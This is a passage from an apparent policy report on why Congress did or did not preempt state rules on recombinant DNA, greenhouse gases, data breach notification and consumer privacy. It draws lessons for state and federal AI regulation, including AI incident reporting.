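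Under Zimmerman's version, a state or city could keep a stricter rule only if the rule was necessary to protect health or the environment. The state or city would have had to apply to the federal health secretary, much as California applies to EPA for a waiver. *Local Control of Recombinant DNA Research* (2021) notes that "necessary" usually requires strict proof. A city would have struggled to provide such proof of a danger nobody had yet observed.

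University administrators lobbied hard for strong preemption, and environmental and public interest groups lobbied against it. *Red Tape and DNA*, Chira's June 1978 article in Harvard's student newspaper, reports that Harvard and two other universities formed Friends of DNA, a group that had its own lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about seventy-five universities. Harvard said uniform rules would spare researchers overlapping paperwork and let them choose a university without worrying about local law. The White House had first proposed a bill without preemption but was by then willing to accept moderate preemption. One of its officials said Cambridge seemed to have found a workable compromise and the administration would "hate to override" it.

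### Why none of them passed

During 1977 many scientists came to believe that they had overestimated the danger. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist, concluded from experiments that *E. coli* K-12, a weakened laboratory strain, posed no danger to people when used for this work. In June infectious disease experts whom NIH had assembled at Falmouth, Massachusetts, found the alleged hazards unsubstantiated. Another study suggested that similar gene exchanges happened in nature.

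This evidence did not stop the bills by itself. A Senate committee reported on S. 1217 in July 1977, a month after the Falmouth meeting, and two House committees reported on H.R. 11192 the following spring. Not everyone accepted the evidence. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that NIH was relaxing its rules without scientific criteria and had no program to measure the risk.

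But the new findings gave scientists a strong argument to take to Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment describes a concerted campaign by scientists to circulate reassuring reports, some still in draft, and attack Kennedy's bill in particular. Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories* that some of the people who had first raised the alarm now thought the research could be completely safe. They also feared that a federal law would let cities and states impose harsher limits or ban the work.

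The researchers' change of mind fits the earlier account of defensive preemption, because by late 1977 they faced a Senate bill that would have imposed burdensome controls without guaranteeing protection from local rules. They also had reason to expect NIH to relax its guidelines, so any statute that might delay this became less attractive.

The dispute over preemption made a compromise harder. Harvard would not accept a bill without preemption, and Kennedy opposed a complete federal override. Chira reported that influential senators disagreed with Kennedy, who was losing enthusiasm for the bill. The Office of Technology Assessment gives preemption less weight. It attributes the loss of momentum to the new evidence, the scientists' lobbying and the larger role that NIH's advisory committee had taken on. Chira was writing from a university at the centre of the preemption dispute and may have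 exaggerated the dispute's importance. Zimmerman's explanation is that the 1977 bills contained so much administrative detail that amendments overwhelmed them.

The dispute over preemption probably did much to block a deal in 1978, but falling estimates of the risk better explain why Congress did not try harder afterwards. In June 1978 Kennedy and five other senators acknowledged that legislation was unlikely and urged the health department to use its existing powers. In 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson introduced a much milder bill, which would only have required laboratories outside the NIH guidelines to report their work. Congress took no action on it.

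### Guidelines instead of a law

The health department had already declined a 1976 request from two environmental groups to use its power over communicable diseases to impose binding rules on every laboratory. Its lawyers doubted that the power extended that far. In December 1978 the Food and Drug Administration announced plans to require companies to follow the guidelines to get approval for products made with recombinant DNA. Several respondents questioned its authority, and officials drew up a procedure for voluntary compliance instead.

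Most companies chose to comply, according to Johnson. NIH also had some practical influence over them. From October 1979 it approved companies' requests to grow large cultures, of up to 750 litres, on condition that they let its observers inspect their facilities. But the guidelines' only direct penalty was the loss of federal research money, which meant little to a company that received none.

NIH relaxed the guidelines in several steps:

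| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Exempted some experiments, lowered containment for almost all others and let local safety committees approve projects |
| January 1980 | Allowed most experiments with the K-12 strain at the lowest containment levels |
| November 1980 | Stopped reviewing local committees' decisions where the guidelines already set a containment level |
| July 1981 | Exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
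| April 1982 | Simplified the rules further but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

About 80% of studies used the E. coli strain K-12, so the 1981 exemption covered much of the field. The 1978 revision relaxed the guidelines but also reserved a fifth of the seats on each local safety committee for members of the public with no tie to the institution. In 1982, NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory, rejecting a proposal by David Baltimore and another scientist to make them a voluntary code.

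A statute passed in 1977 might have been harder to adjust, but that would have depended largely on its wording. H.R. 11192, for example, would have let the health secretary revise the rules and would have expired after two years.

### The local laws that remain

Companies in the Boston area came to value local regulation. Biogen, an early biotechnology firm, chose Cambridge for a laboratory in 1980 because it wanted to be near the universities and because the political fight there was largely over. The city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and Biogen worked with officials to revive and extend it. In 1981 the council passed a new version that covered industrial production. Biogen accepted inspections and health monitoring but persuaded the city not to require a new permit every year.

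Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried to set up in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA work. About 200 residents came to discuss its plans, and officials considered banning the work. The company gave up on the site and later settled in Cambridge.

Scheffler found that lenders preferred this kind of certainty too, because public opposition could delay an expensive laboratory. An industry association offered towns a model ordinance based on Cambridge's, and by 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had rules. But some early companies in California looked for towns with lenient rules or none.

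Cambridge still had its ordinance and city committee in 2022, according to the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022). New York has also kept its law, according to the New York State Senate's *Recombinant DNA Experiments*. The law provides a shorter certification process for work that meets federal rules and bars local governments from regulating the research, according to FindLaw's *PBH § 3222. Certification*. This gives New York's universities and companies the protection from city councils that Harvard sought from Congress but did not get. Maryland, by contrast, put a five-year limit on its law.

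### Comparisons with AI

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) cites a 2015 study by Grace that compared the concerns at Asilomar with those about AI. In both cases, experts tried to reason about new and complicated risks before any disaster had occurred. Both fields also depended on a fairly small group of specialists, which makes it easier for them to agree on a pause or a common standard.

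*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses Asilomar to argue that careful controls need not hold back science, since decades of research followed without a documented public health incident. The record shows that research flourished after a pause and under rules, but it is weaker evidence that the rules prevented harm, because there would also have been no incidents if the danger had been small from the start.

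NIH could enforce its guidelines without a new law because government grants paid for much of the early recombinant DNA research. Private companies pay for most frontier AI development, so a federal agency cannot control them by threatening to withdraw grants. These companies are more like the biotechnology firms, which followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily unless a state or city required them to. The recombinant DNA bills also lost support as scientists became less worried, so their failure is a poor guide to what Congress would do about a technology whose developers were becoming more worried.

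## Greenhouse gases and a forecast that failed

Many scientists had turned against a federal law on recombinant DNA before the bills failed, but large companies and environmental groups were still asking for a climate law when the Senate gave up on one. In 2007, DeShazo and Freeman had predicted that this shared demand would soon produce a federal law. Scholars usually explain why Congress followed the states after it has done so, and a forecast is a harder test of the theory.

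### The state laws behind the forecast

In 2002 California passed the first state law to limit greenhouse gases from cars. In 2006 it set a cap to return its total emissions to their 1990 level by 2020. Several north-eastern states had agreed in 2005 to cap carbon dioxide from their power plants through the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a trading scheme that began in 2009. Many states also set renewable power quotas, which require electricity suppliers to get a minimum share of their power from sources such as wind and sunlight. Legal Planet's *Should State Cap and Trade Programs Be Preempted?* (2009) counted twenty-nine states with such quotas, and fifteen that had been set to copy California's car standards.

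State action on greenhouse gases was odd because the gases mix throughout the atmosphere, so a state that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and gets a tiny share of the benefit. DeShazo and Freeman accepted that the usual reasons for wanting a federal floor did not apply. They based their forecast instead on defensive preemption and on campaigners' frustration with state action.

They also thought the law was "likely to soon contain" a cap-and-trade scheme, in which the government limits total emissions and issues allowances to emit one tonne each. Suppose two power plants each emit 100 tonnes and receive 80 allowances. One can cut emissions for $10 a tonne and the other for $50. If each cuts 20 tonnes, together they spend $1,200. If the first cuts 40 and sells its 20 spare allowances to the second, the cuts cost $400. Industry liked the savings. Environmentalists often oppose trading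 because it can leave one neighbourhood with dirtier air, but they minded it less here because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted.

### The House bill

For two years the forecast looked good. In 2007 business executives and the leaders of large environmental groups launched the U.S. Climate Action Partnership to lobby for a national cap-and-trade law. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013), a study of the cap-and-trade campaign, recounts that both main presidential candidates supported some version of the idea in 2008. Buzbee's *State Greenhouse Gas Regulation, Federal Climate Change Legislation, and the Preemption Sword* described a broad consensus among scholars in 2009 that state environmental laws had led once hostile industries to prefer federal ones. State laws were probably not the only reason for business support, since the Environmental Defense Fund,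 a partnership member, had been courting business leaders since the 1980s.

On June 26, 2009, the House passed the Waxman-Markey bill by 219 votes to 212. The bill aimed to cut emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below it by 2050. To win votes, its sponsors chose to give away many allowances instead of auctioning them. Buzbee thought this would have little effect on long-run emissions, because the cap stayed the same, but would weaken the immediate pressure on polluters to cut.

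The bill would have barred states from running their own trading schemes for six years while the federal market got started. It left them free to regulate greenhouse gases in other ways, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Climate Legislation Federalism Choices*. There was a good economic argument for displacing the state schemes. If California forced its companies to emit less under a national cap, those companies could sell their spare allowances to companies elsewhere, and total emissions would not change. Californians would pay for the cuts, and polluters in other states would get cheaper allowances. *State Eyes on the Climate Policy Prize* warned that residents of the stricter states could end up subsidising the rest of the country. A state could avoid this by retiring the spare allowances so that nobody could use them, which the bill expressly allowed.

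Members of Congress disagreed about how much more state law to displace. Representatives John Dingell and Rick Boucher had described preemption as politically necessary to pass a climate law, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Cooperative Federalism and Climate Change*. In early 2010 Senators John Kerry, Lindsey Graham and Joseph Lieberman were drafting a new bill that seemed likely to make the ban on state trading permanent and perhaps to limit EPA's powers. Fourteen senators and a group of state environmental officials wrote to them to defend state authority.

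### Why the Senate gave up

In July 2010 Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, abandoned the effort because no version of the bill could come close to sixty votes. The House vote gives a rough idea of the gap. The last column below assumes that senators in early 2010 would have split in the same proportions as House members of their party.

| | House votes for | House votes against | Share in favour | Senate seats, early 2010 | Senate votes at the same rate |
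|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and allied independents | 211 | 44 | 83% | 59 | 49 |
| Republicans | 8 | 168 | 5% | 41 | 2 |
| Total | 219 | 212 | 51% | 100 | 51 |

On these figures, the bill would have had a bare majority but fallen nine votes short of ending a filibuster. The real shortfall was probably larger, because a small coal state has as many senators as California and support fell after the House vote.

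Some environmentalists blamed the recession for the climate bill's failure. Skocpol doubts this, because the House passed the bill during the downturn and Congress passed an equally ambitious health care law in March 2010. But Democrats got the health bill through its main Senate vote with sixty votes from their own side, whereas a climate bill needed Republicans. So even though the health bill passed, the recession could have deterred the few senators the climate bill depended on.

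A climate bill needed Republican votes because Democrats from states that produced coal or oil, or burned a lot of coal for electricity, were expected to vote against it. The Climate Action Partnership counted on its business members to deliver those votes, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013).

The plan was reasonable when the partnership made it. Senators from both parties had backed cap-and-trade bills in 2003, 2005 and 2008, though none got sixty votes either. The Republican John McCain had repeatedly co-sponsored limits on carbon. But in the summer of 2009, protesters from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, confronted members of Congress at public meetings over the climate and health bills. By 2010 no Republican senator would support any version of cap and trade. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and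 trade fight* agrees that environmentalists noticed the change in the Republican Party too late, and adds that they barely fought back that summer.

Another article in Grist put more of the blame on President Obama, who had the most power to set the agenda. Skocpol replies to such complaints that Obama helped round up the last votes in the House but had no obvious way to win over Republican senators whom experienced lobbyists could not persuade.

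Polarisation seems to best explain why the forecast failed. Opposition from energy states was already obvious in 2007 and made Republican votes essential, but the loss of nearly all Republican support was new. Defensive preemption theory doesn't explain why legislators would vote for a federal law that their party's activists oppose.

The theory also works less well when companies face very different state rules. A carmaker sells in every state, but a coal plant in Kentucky faced no state emissions cap. Its cost under state rules, *kc* in the earlier formula, was zero, so any costly federal rule would leave it worse off. State caps therefore gave power companies a reason to want a federal law mainly in states whose senators already supported one.

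### The Supreme Court and the car agreement

The federal government did limit greenhouse gases, but under a law that Congress had passed decades earlier. In 1999 environmental groups petitioned EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars under the Clean Air Act. EPA refused, concluding that the act did not authorise rules to address climate change, according to the Federal Bar Association's *Climate Change* (2009). In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the act. EPA therefore had to decide whether they endangered public health or welfare, and either regulate them or give a valid scientific reason not to, as Mondaq's *The Future of Climate Change Regulation and Litigation* explains. In December 2009 EPA concluded in its *endangerment finding* that six greenhouse gases did endanger the public.

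By then the government had a deal with the car industry. Obama announced it on May 19, 2009, beside state governors and car executives, Time reported. Fuel economy standards would rise from 27.5 to 39 miles per gallon for cars and from 23.1 to 30 for passenger trucks by 2016. EPA would grant California the waiver for its own greenhouse gas rules, and California would then defer to the federal program for model years 2012 to 2016. Carmakers would drop their lawsuits against the state's rules, according to *President Forges Common Ground with Diverse Regional Interests on Climate Security*, an advocacy group's press release.

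*The Obama Administration's National Auto Policy* (Freeman, 2011) gives several reasons why everyone agreed: the administration was new, the American carmakers were in crisis and receiving a federal bailout, the Supreme Court had just ruled, and all sides were tired of a thirty-year fight over fuel economy. Freeman, who had co-written the 2007 forecast, was Obama's adviser on energy and climate change at the time and so was not a detached observer. The companies and California put their promises in commitment letters. EPA and the federal car-safety agency, which sets fuel economy standards, then completed a joint rule in 2010. It contained the first binding federal limits on greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act, and it led to rules for power plants and other large fixed sources.

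Carmakers got defensive preemption without a new statute. They had faced a costly California rule that other states planned to copy, and the deal gave them a single national program instead. It may also have weakened their interest in a climate law, since it solved their main problem with state rules five weeks before the House voted.

Sunstein (2018), in *Changing Climate Change, 2009-2016*, concludes that the executive branch can do "a great deal" without Congress, and that the Obama administration's use of existing powers, together with market forces, cut emissions significantly. Freeman (2020), in *The Environmental Protection Agency's Role in U.S. Climate Policy*, stresses how much this depended on circumstances, since EPA acted only after the Supreme Court had confirmed its authority and under a president who strongly supported the effort.

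### The repeal of 2026

A later agreement aimed to raise fuel economy to 54.5 miles per gallon by 2025, but the industry wanted to back out after Donald Trump became president in 2017, according to *Don't Roll Back the Vehicle Fuel Standards* (Freeman, 2017). Trump's first administration moved to freeze the standards. During his second, on February 12, 2026, EPA rescinded the endangerment finding and repealed every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles.

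According to Harvard EELP, an environmental law program, EPA's reasons were that the Clean Air Act does not cover pollutants without direct local or regional effects, that new American vehicles emit too little to endanger the public, and that regulating them is costly and futile. The 2025 proposal had also argued that climate science was too uncertain, relying on a report by a panel of five scientists whom the Energy Department had recruited. In January 2026 a federal court ruled that the department had broken the law on open meetings and balanced membership when it used the panel.

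Health and environmental groups, eighteen young people, an electric vehicle trade association, and a coalition of states and cities all challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. The case has moved slowly, partly because the challengers wanted the court to wait until EPA answered their request to reconsider, which they had made because EPA relied on modelling that the public never had a chance to comment on (Climate Litigation Database, *American Public Health Association v. EPA*). In April the court put off setting a timetable for the main arguments until it had dealt with preliminary motions (Menton 2026, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*). It had issued no final decision by December 8 (Johansson 2026, *GHG Standards Repeal*). In September EPA also repealed most of its 2024 carbon limits for power plants, and that repeal is in court too.

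A future administration's power to regulate greenhouse gases depends on which of EPA's reasons for the repeal the courts accept. If they uphold it only because vehicle emissions are too small to matter, a future administration could look at the evidence again and issue a new finding. But Harvard EELP warns that if the courts agree that the Clean Air Act gives EPA no power over greenhouse gases, no later administration could regulate them under the act. Congress would then have to pass a new law, which would again need sixty votes in the Senate. Harvard EELP expects the Supreme Court to make the final decision (*Eliminating the Foundation*, 2026).

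### Agency rules and acts of Congress

The car agreement became a binding rule in about a year, while the climate bill never reached sixty votes. But a later administration could repeal the car rule without Congress. Rules based on old statutes are also easy to challenge in court, as the Niskanen Center (2021) warned. In 2022, for example, the Supreme Court limited EPA's power to cut emissions by shifting power generation to cleaner sources.

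A statute would probably have lasted longer. After the 2010 elections, Republicans in Congress tried and failed to pass a law taking away EPA's power over greenhouse gases. In 2026 EPA itself gave up that power, without any change to the Clean Air Act. Congress could still have weakened a statute by adding exemptions or refusing to fund enforcement. Measures that pass by simple majority are also easier to undo. In 2022 Congress used budget reconciliation to create large clean energy subsidies, and in 2025 a new majority used the same procedure to cut many of them.

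Twenty-four years after California's car law, Congress still has not set a general limit on greenhouse gases. Waxman-Markey would have banned state trading schemes, but it never became law, and California and the north-eastern states still run theirs. Mondaq reports that state and local governments have been expanding their climate rules as EPA withdraws its own.

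## Data breach notification

A breach notification law requires an organisation that loses people's personal data, such as Social Security or credit card numbers, to tell them. California passed the first such law in 2002, and by 2018 every state had one. The federal government has made rules for a few sectors, but Congress has never passed a general law. Party opposition, which did so much to sink the climate bill, seems to have mattered less here. In 2007 Republicans and Democrats alike said that a national breach law was a good idea, according to Mark (2007), in *When Is a Breach a Breach?*

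### California's law and the ChoicePoint breach

California's governor approved *SB 1386* (2002) on September 25, 2002, and it took effect on July 1, 2003. The law requires a company to tell Californians if an unauthorised person acquires their unencrypted personal information, or if the company reasonably believes this has happened. It originally set no deadline in days, but required notice in "the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay". *California Civil Code Section 1798.82* (2011) still contained that wording.

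FindLaw's *California Raises the Bar on Data Security and Privacy* reports that the bill passed almost unanimously and covers companies that keep their records outside the state. Joe Simitian, one of the legislators who introduced it, wanted people to know when they were at risk so they could protect themselves, and wanted to give companies a reason to improve their security. He later credited its passage partly to a spelling error, a news story on page three and "the intellectual quirks of a lame-duck Senator".

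A company's duty to report a breach depends on where its customers live. An Oregon retailer that lost data on customers in Oregon and California had to warn the Californians, but at first no state law required it to warn the Oregonians. Many people learned of this gap in 2005 from a breach at ChoicePoint, a data broker that sold personal records. ChoicePoint admitted that without California's law it would not have told any of the potential victims, according to eWeek's *Congress Still AWOL on Data Breach Disclosures*. Members of Congress responded with bills and at least four hearings that year, but state legislatures moved faster.

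### How the laws spread

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, made what they believed was the first attempt to measure the laws' effect. To do so, Romanosky and colleagues recorded when each law took effect. The table adds later counts from Stevens (2012), in *Data Security Breach Notification Laws*, the Congressional Research Service's *Data Security and Breach Notification Legislation* and Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*

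| Date | States with a breach notification law |
|---|---|
| End of 2004 | 1 |
| End of 2005 | 9 |
| End of 2006 | 28 |
| End of 2007 | 36 |
| End of 2008 | 42 |
| End of 2009 | 45 |
| April 2012 | 46 |
| 2015 | 47 |
| 2018 | 50 |

States with more identity theft did not pass laws earlier or faster. The median bill took four months from filing to the governor's signature. Legislators could cite other states that had already acted, which made a new law look less risky. Forty-five states adopted the policy before Romanosky and colleagues published an estimate of whether it worked, so their legislators had no results to cite. States mostly copied one another, with little of the learning from experiments that Brandeis's readers hoped for.

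The state laws were not exact copies, and California, Alabama and Texas show how much they still vary. The deadlines compared here come from Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026).

| | California | Alabama | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers notice | An unauthorised person has acquired the data, or probably has | The same, but only if substantial harm is reasonably likely | An unauthorised person has acquired the data, or probably has |
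| Deadline | 30 days | 45 days | 60 days |
| Who can sue | Injured customers and the attorney general | The attorney general | The attorney general |

Thirty-one jurisdictions, counting the District of Columbia, still set no number of days for notification. Twenty-four jurisdictions let individuals sue over notification, and 36 require companies to tell the attorney general or another state agency as well as the people affected.

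Suppose a company loses data on customers in all three states in the table and concludes that nobody is likely to suffer harm. It must notify the customers in California and Texas, but not those in Alabama. It can obey all three laws by notifying everyone within 30 days. Some details vary, such as what the notice must contain and which officials must get a copy, but no state forbids a company from warning people sooner than the law requires.

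### Why Congress never passed a general law

Members of Congress introduced 43 bills on data breaches between 2005 and April 2015, according to Morning Consult's *Effort for Federal Data Breach Standard Turns on State Laws* (2015). None became law, and neither did the later proposals that Kesari describes.

Companies may have had less need for a federal law once they had learned to follow the strictest state's rules. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told a hearing that national businesses often did this, according to Roll Call's *Identity Theft* (2015). Pallone had a reason to say so, since he was arguing against a weaker federal standard, but Kesari independently suggests that companies may have adapted their national practices to the early state laws, so that later ones changed little. Following the strictest rule is cheaper for breach notification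 than it was for carmakers, because a company that applies California's breach rule everywhere pays most of the extra cost only if it has a breach, while a carmaker that builds every car to California's standard pays more on every car.

It also helped that the laws were alike. JD Supra's *Data breach notification laws* calls them similar but not uniform. By the earlier formula for overlapping rules, if only 2% of each additional law is new to a company, 47 laws cost it 1.92 times as much as one, less than two entirely different laws would.

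Yet companies kept asking for a federal law. In 2015 a spokesman for the Retail Industry Leaders Association said the group wanted a national standard that would displace state laws, according to Route Fifty's *States at odds with feds on data breach proposals* (2015). So the similarity of state laws can explain why companies could manage without a federal statute, but not why Congress kept rejecting one they wanted.

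The companies' aims help explain that. A company that already follows the strictest state's law saves a little paperwork under a uniform rule. It saves much more if that rule is weaker, for example by requiring no notice when harm is unlikely. Members of Congress and witnesses were still arguing about that exception, and about whether to displace 47 state laws, at the hearing described in CIO's *Old arguments may bog down US data breach notification legislation*.

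Consumer advocates had little reason to agree to such a bargain. Moy (2015), testifying to a House committee, recommended a narrow federal law that would set minimum standards and let states exceed them. Pallone said he could not support a bill that displaced strong state laws and "replaces them with one weak federal standard". State attorneys general also stood to lose their role in enforcement. One law professor pointed out that any of 47 of them could pursue a company after a large breach.

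Their position had grown stronger as the laws spread. At the end of 2005, a federal law would have given a new right to people in 41 states, so advocates might have accepted some preemption in return. By 2015, it would have given that right to people in only three states, and could have weakened the law in the other 47 if it limited what states could require. This fits Fu and Phillips-Robins's view that Congress is most likely to act after state laws have begun to multiply but before they are entrenched. For breach laws, that period was short, perhaps 2005 to 2008.

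Rivalry between committees may have wasted much of it. Mark reports that the Senate Judiciary and Commerce committees both claimed jurisdiction over the subject in 2005 and 2006, and that House committees had the same dispute. Each committee could produce its own bill, and somebody then had to reconcile the bills before a floor vote.

The events of 2015 are a partial test of how much this rivalry mattered. Jim Halpert, a lawyer who followed the bills, called the Senate "the graveyard of federal breach notices" but thought that year could be different, according to IAPP's *National breach standard takes a step forward*. The Senate Judiciary Committee had so far shown no interest in the usual dispute, and a Democratic and a Republican senator were drafting a bill that might get sixty votes. Congress still passed nothing. Large breaches at Target and other retailers had revived several bills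 in 2014, when the main obstacle was preemption, according to Insurance Journal's *State Laws Complicate Data Breach Notification Policy*.

Preemption therefore seems the best explanation for the later failures, with committee rivalry more important in the first few years. By 2022 the sponsors of a broad federal privacy bill had stopped trying to displace the state breach laws, and their bill expressly preserved them.

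### Federal rules for particular sectors

Federal rules on breaches apply mostly to particular sectors, such as banking and health care. Of the three rules below, one is meant to tell patients when their records are breached, one to tell investors about losses, and one to help the government spot an attack before it spreads.

| Rule | Who must report | Who gets the report | Deadline | Status in 2026 |
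|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health data, under a 2009 act | Health care providers, insurers and their contractors | Patients and the federal health department | 60 days after discovering the breach | In force |
| Listed companies, 2023 | Companies with publicly traded shares | Investors, through a public filing | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | In use, but under pressure from industry |
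| Critical infrastructure, under a 2022 act | An estimated 316,244 organisations in sixteen sectors, as proposed | The federal cybersecurity agency | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Not yet binding |

Congress required health organisations to report breaches in the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act, part of the 2009 economic stimulus law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made the rule for listed companies under powers it already had. In its 2018 guidance, the SEC had told companies they might have to disclose a breach but gave no clear test, according to the Congressional Research Service.

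Under the 2023 rule, a company must publicly describe an incident within four business days of deciding that it is *material*, which roughly means important to investors. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that the company must also assess materiality promptly, so it cannot extend the deadline by delaying that decision.

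The SEC's two Republican commissioners opposed parts of the rule, and a Republican majority now controls the commission, LexBlog reports. On April 10, 2026, five financial trade associations asked the SEC to rescind the incident rule or narrow it significantly, according to the legal blog Free Writings. Companies were still filing reports under the rule that June. One of them, River Financial Corp, amended its first report three times as it learned more, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a vendor of company filings. As these amendments illustrate, a short deadline may require a company to report before it understands what happened.

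The critical infrastructure rule shows that a federal duty can take years to arrive even after Congress has voted for it. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act became law on March 15, 2022, as part of a large spending bill. It left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which published a proposed rule in April 2024. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* (2026) puts the estimated number of organisations covered at 316,244. Many commenters wanted a narrower scope, less burden and closer alignment with other federal reporting rules.

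CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule. It scheduled more public meetings for the spring of 2026, then postponed them when its parent department's funding lapsed. By July it hoped to finish in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The rule reached the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). More than four and a half years after the act passed, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

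### Does notice reduce identity theft?

Notification could reduce identity theft in two ways. People who receive a letter can freeze their credit or close an account before a thief uses their information. Companies may improve their security to avoid the expense and embarrassment of sending letters.

Romanosky and colleagues tested the combined effect with identity theft reports that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission. They divided 2002 to 2009 into sixteen half-year periods, giving 800 observations across fifty states, and estimated an equation of this form:

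log(*reports*<sub>st</sub>) = β × *law*<sub>st</sub> + *controls*<sub>st</sub> + θ<sub>s</sub> + λ<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>st</sub>

Here *law* is 1 if state *s* had a breach law in period *t* and 0 otherwise. θ accounts for lasting differences between states, λ for changes that affected the whole country at once, and ε for the remaining variation. The controls include income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. β therefore measures how much reports in a state changed, relative to other states, once its law took effect.

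The published estimate is a fall of 6.1%. An earlier draft of the study put it at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. The draft's figures imply roughly 13,600 fewer reports a year if every state had a law.

The effect is modest, and so far the evidence for it is too. When the draft used reports per 100,000 people instead of their logarithm, the fall was about 4% and only marginally significant. An earlier analysis with data to 2006 found no significant effect, according to a post by Romanosky republished in *Recommended* (Dissent, 2010). Nineteen of the 28 laws then in force had started in 2006, so there was little time to see results. Victims also report only some identity thefts, and a new law may make them more likely to report. The researchers tried to allow for this by counting newspaper articles about identity theft in each state.

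Many people who received a breach notification letter did nothing. Fewer than a tenth of the 163,000 people affected by the ChoicePoint breach used the free credit monitoring the company offered. ChoicePoint paid $26 million in fines and fees and stayed in business, which may have persuaded other companies that they could afford a breach.

Later studies disagree about whether the laws work. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed laws. Better reporting could hide a real fall, because companies disclosed fewer of their breaches before the law required it. But Greenwood and Vaaler also found no long-term fall in the misuse of data after breaches, which better reporting explains less easily. They suspect that inconsistent standards and poor public information are to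 blame, and suggest that a national law might do better.

Kesari reached a different conclusion by studying each provision of the laws separately, using Federal Trade Commission data up to 2020. For each state that adopted a provision, Kesari built a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of other states whose combined identity theft rate had closely tracked that state's before the change. The estimated effect is the difference between the state's rate and the synthetic control's rate after the change.

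| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify people | −5.55% |
| Notice to the state attorney general | −9.58% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.71% |
| Right of individuals to sue | −3.40% |
| Duty extends to some breaches of encrypted data | −11.46% |
| Time limit for notice | −9.32% |
| No exemption for breaches that the company judges harmless | +4.91% |

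Kesari considers the evidence for the basic duty weak despite its negative estimate, and argues that a federal law would add little by repeating a duty every state already imposes. The larger estimates for notice to officials suggest that regulators can use the information in ways individuals can't, such as investigating a company or recovering money for its customers.

The detailed rankings warrant caution because the data cover only about twenty years and, for some provisions, the synthetic controls matched the real states poorly before the change. The analysis also omits California's original law because there were too few earlier observations to compare. A 2016 study by Sullivan and Maniff also found that notice to regulators and credit agencies reduced identity theft, but it associated time limits and encryption rules with more identity theft.

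### Comparison with AI incident reporting

Of all the duties in these historical cases, breach notification most resembles the duty in some recent state AI laws to report serious safety incidents. Both duties require a company to notice an event, decide whether the law covers it, and send the right information to the right people in time. Neither requires the company to redesign its product, as carmakers had to, or give up a profitable practice, as email marketers would have had to in California.

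A company can usually meet several reporting duties by using the shortest deadline and the broadest definition of an incident. The breach laws suggest that an industry can tolerate fifty such duties for years, despite complaining about them. Differing state rules on AI incident reporting are therefore unlikely to force a federal law on their own, though they may add to the pressure for one if the same state laws also contain costlier requirements.

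The comparison with data breaches is less reliable for deciding what counts as an AI incident. A company can often establish whether an outsider copied a customer file, but people may reasonably disagree about whether an AI model's unexpected behaviour was a safety failure or an ordinary error. A company using the broadest definition would therefore send officials many doubtful cases, along with information it may want to keep from competitors.

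AI incident reports also go mainly to governments, which makes the critical infrastructure act a closer model than the state breach laws. That act has been slow to take effect. If a federal AI law ended state reporting duties as soon as the president signed it, but its own reporting duty had to wait for an agency's final rule, developers could go for years without having to report to anyone.

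## Consumer privacy

A comprehensive consumer privacy law gives people rights over the personal data that companies hold about them, such as the right to see it, delete it or stop its sale. California passed the first in 2018, sixteen years after its breach notification law, and by July 2026 twenty-four states had one. Congress came close to passing a national law in 2022 and 2024. California's leaders helped stop the 2022 bill because it would have displaced their state's law. House Republican leaders stopped the 2024 bill, largely because it would have let individuals sue.

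### A law passed to avoid a ballot measure

Californians can make laws by popular vote. A proposal with enough signatures goes on the ballot, and if it passes, the legislature can amend it only as the measure itself allows. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, paid for a campaign that collected more than 600,000 signatures for a privacy measure. It would have let people sue companies for a wide range of violations, and the legislature would have needed a 70% majority to amend it. Google, Facebook, AT&T and other companies funded a campaign against it.

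Mactaggart offered to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed an acceptable bill by June 28, the last day for taking it off the ballot. Legislators put together the California Consumer Privacy Act in about a week and passed it with no votes against, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it on the deadline. The companies disliked the act but did not fight it hard, because it limited private lawsuits to data breaches and the legislature could later amend it by an ordinary majority. They accepted the act to avoid the stricter ballot measure, much as in defensive preemption but within a single state.

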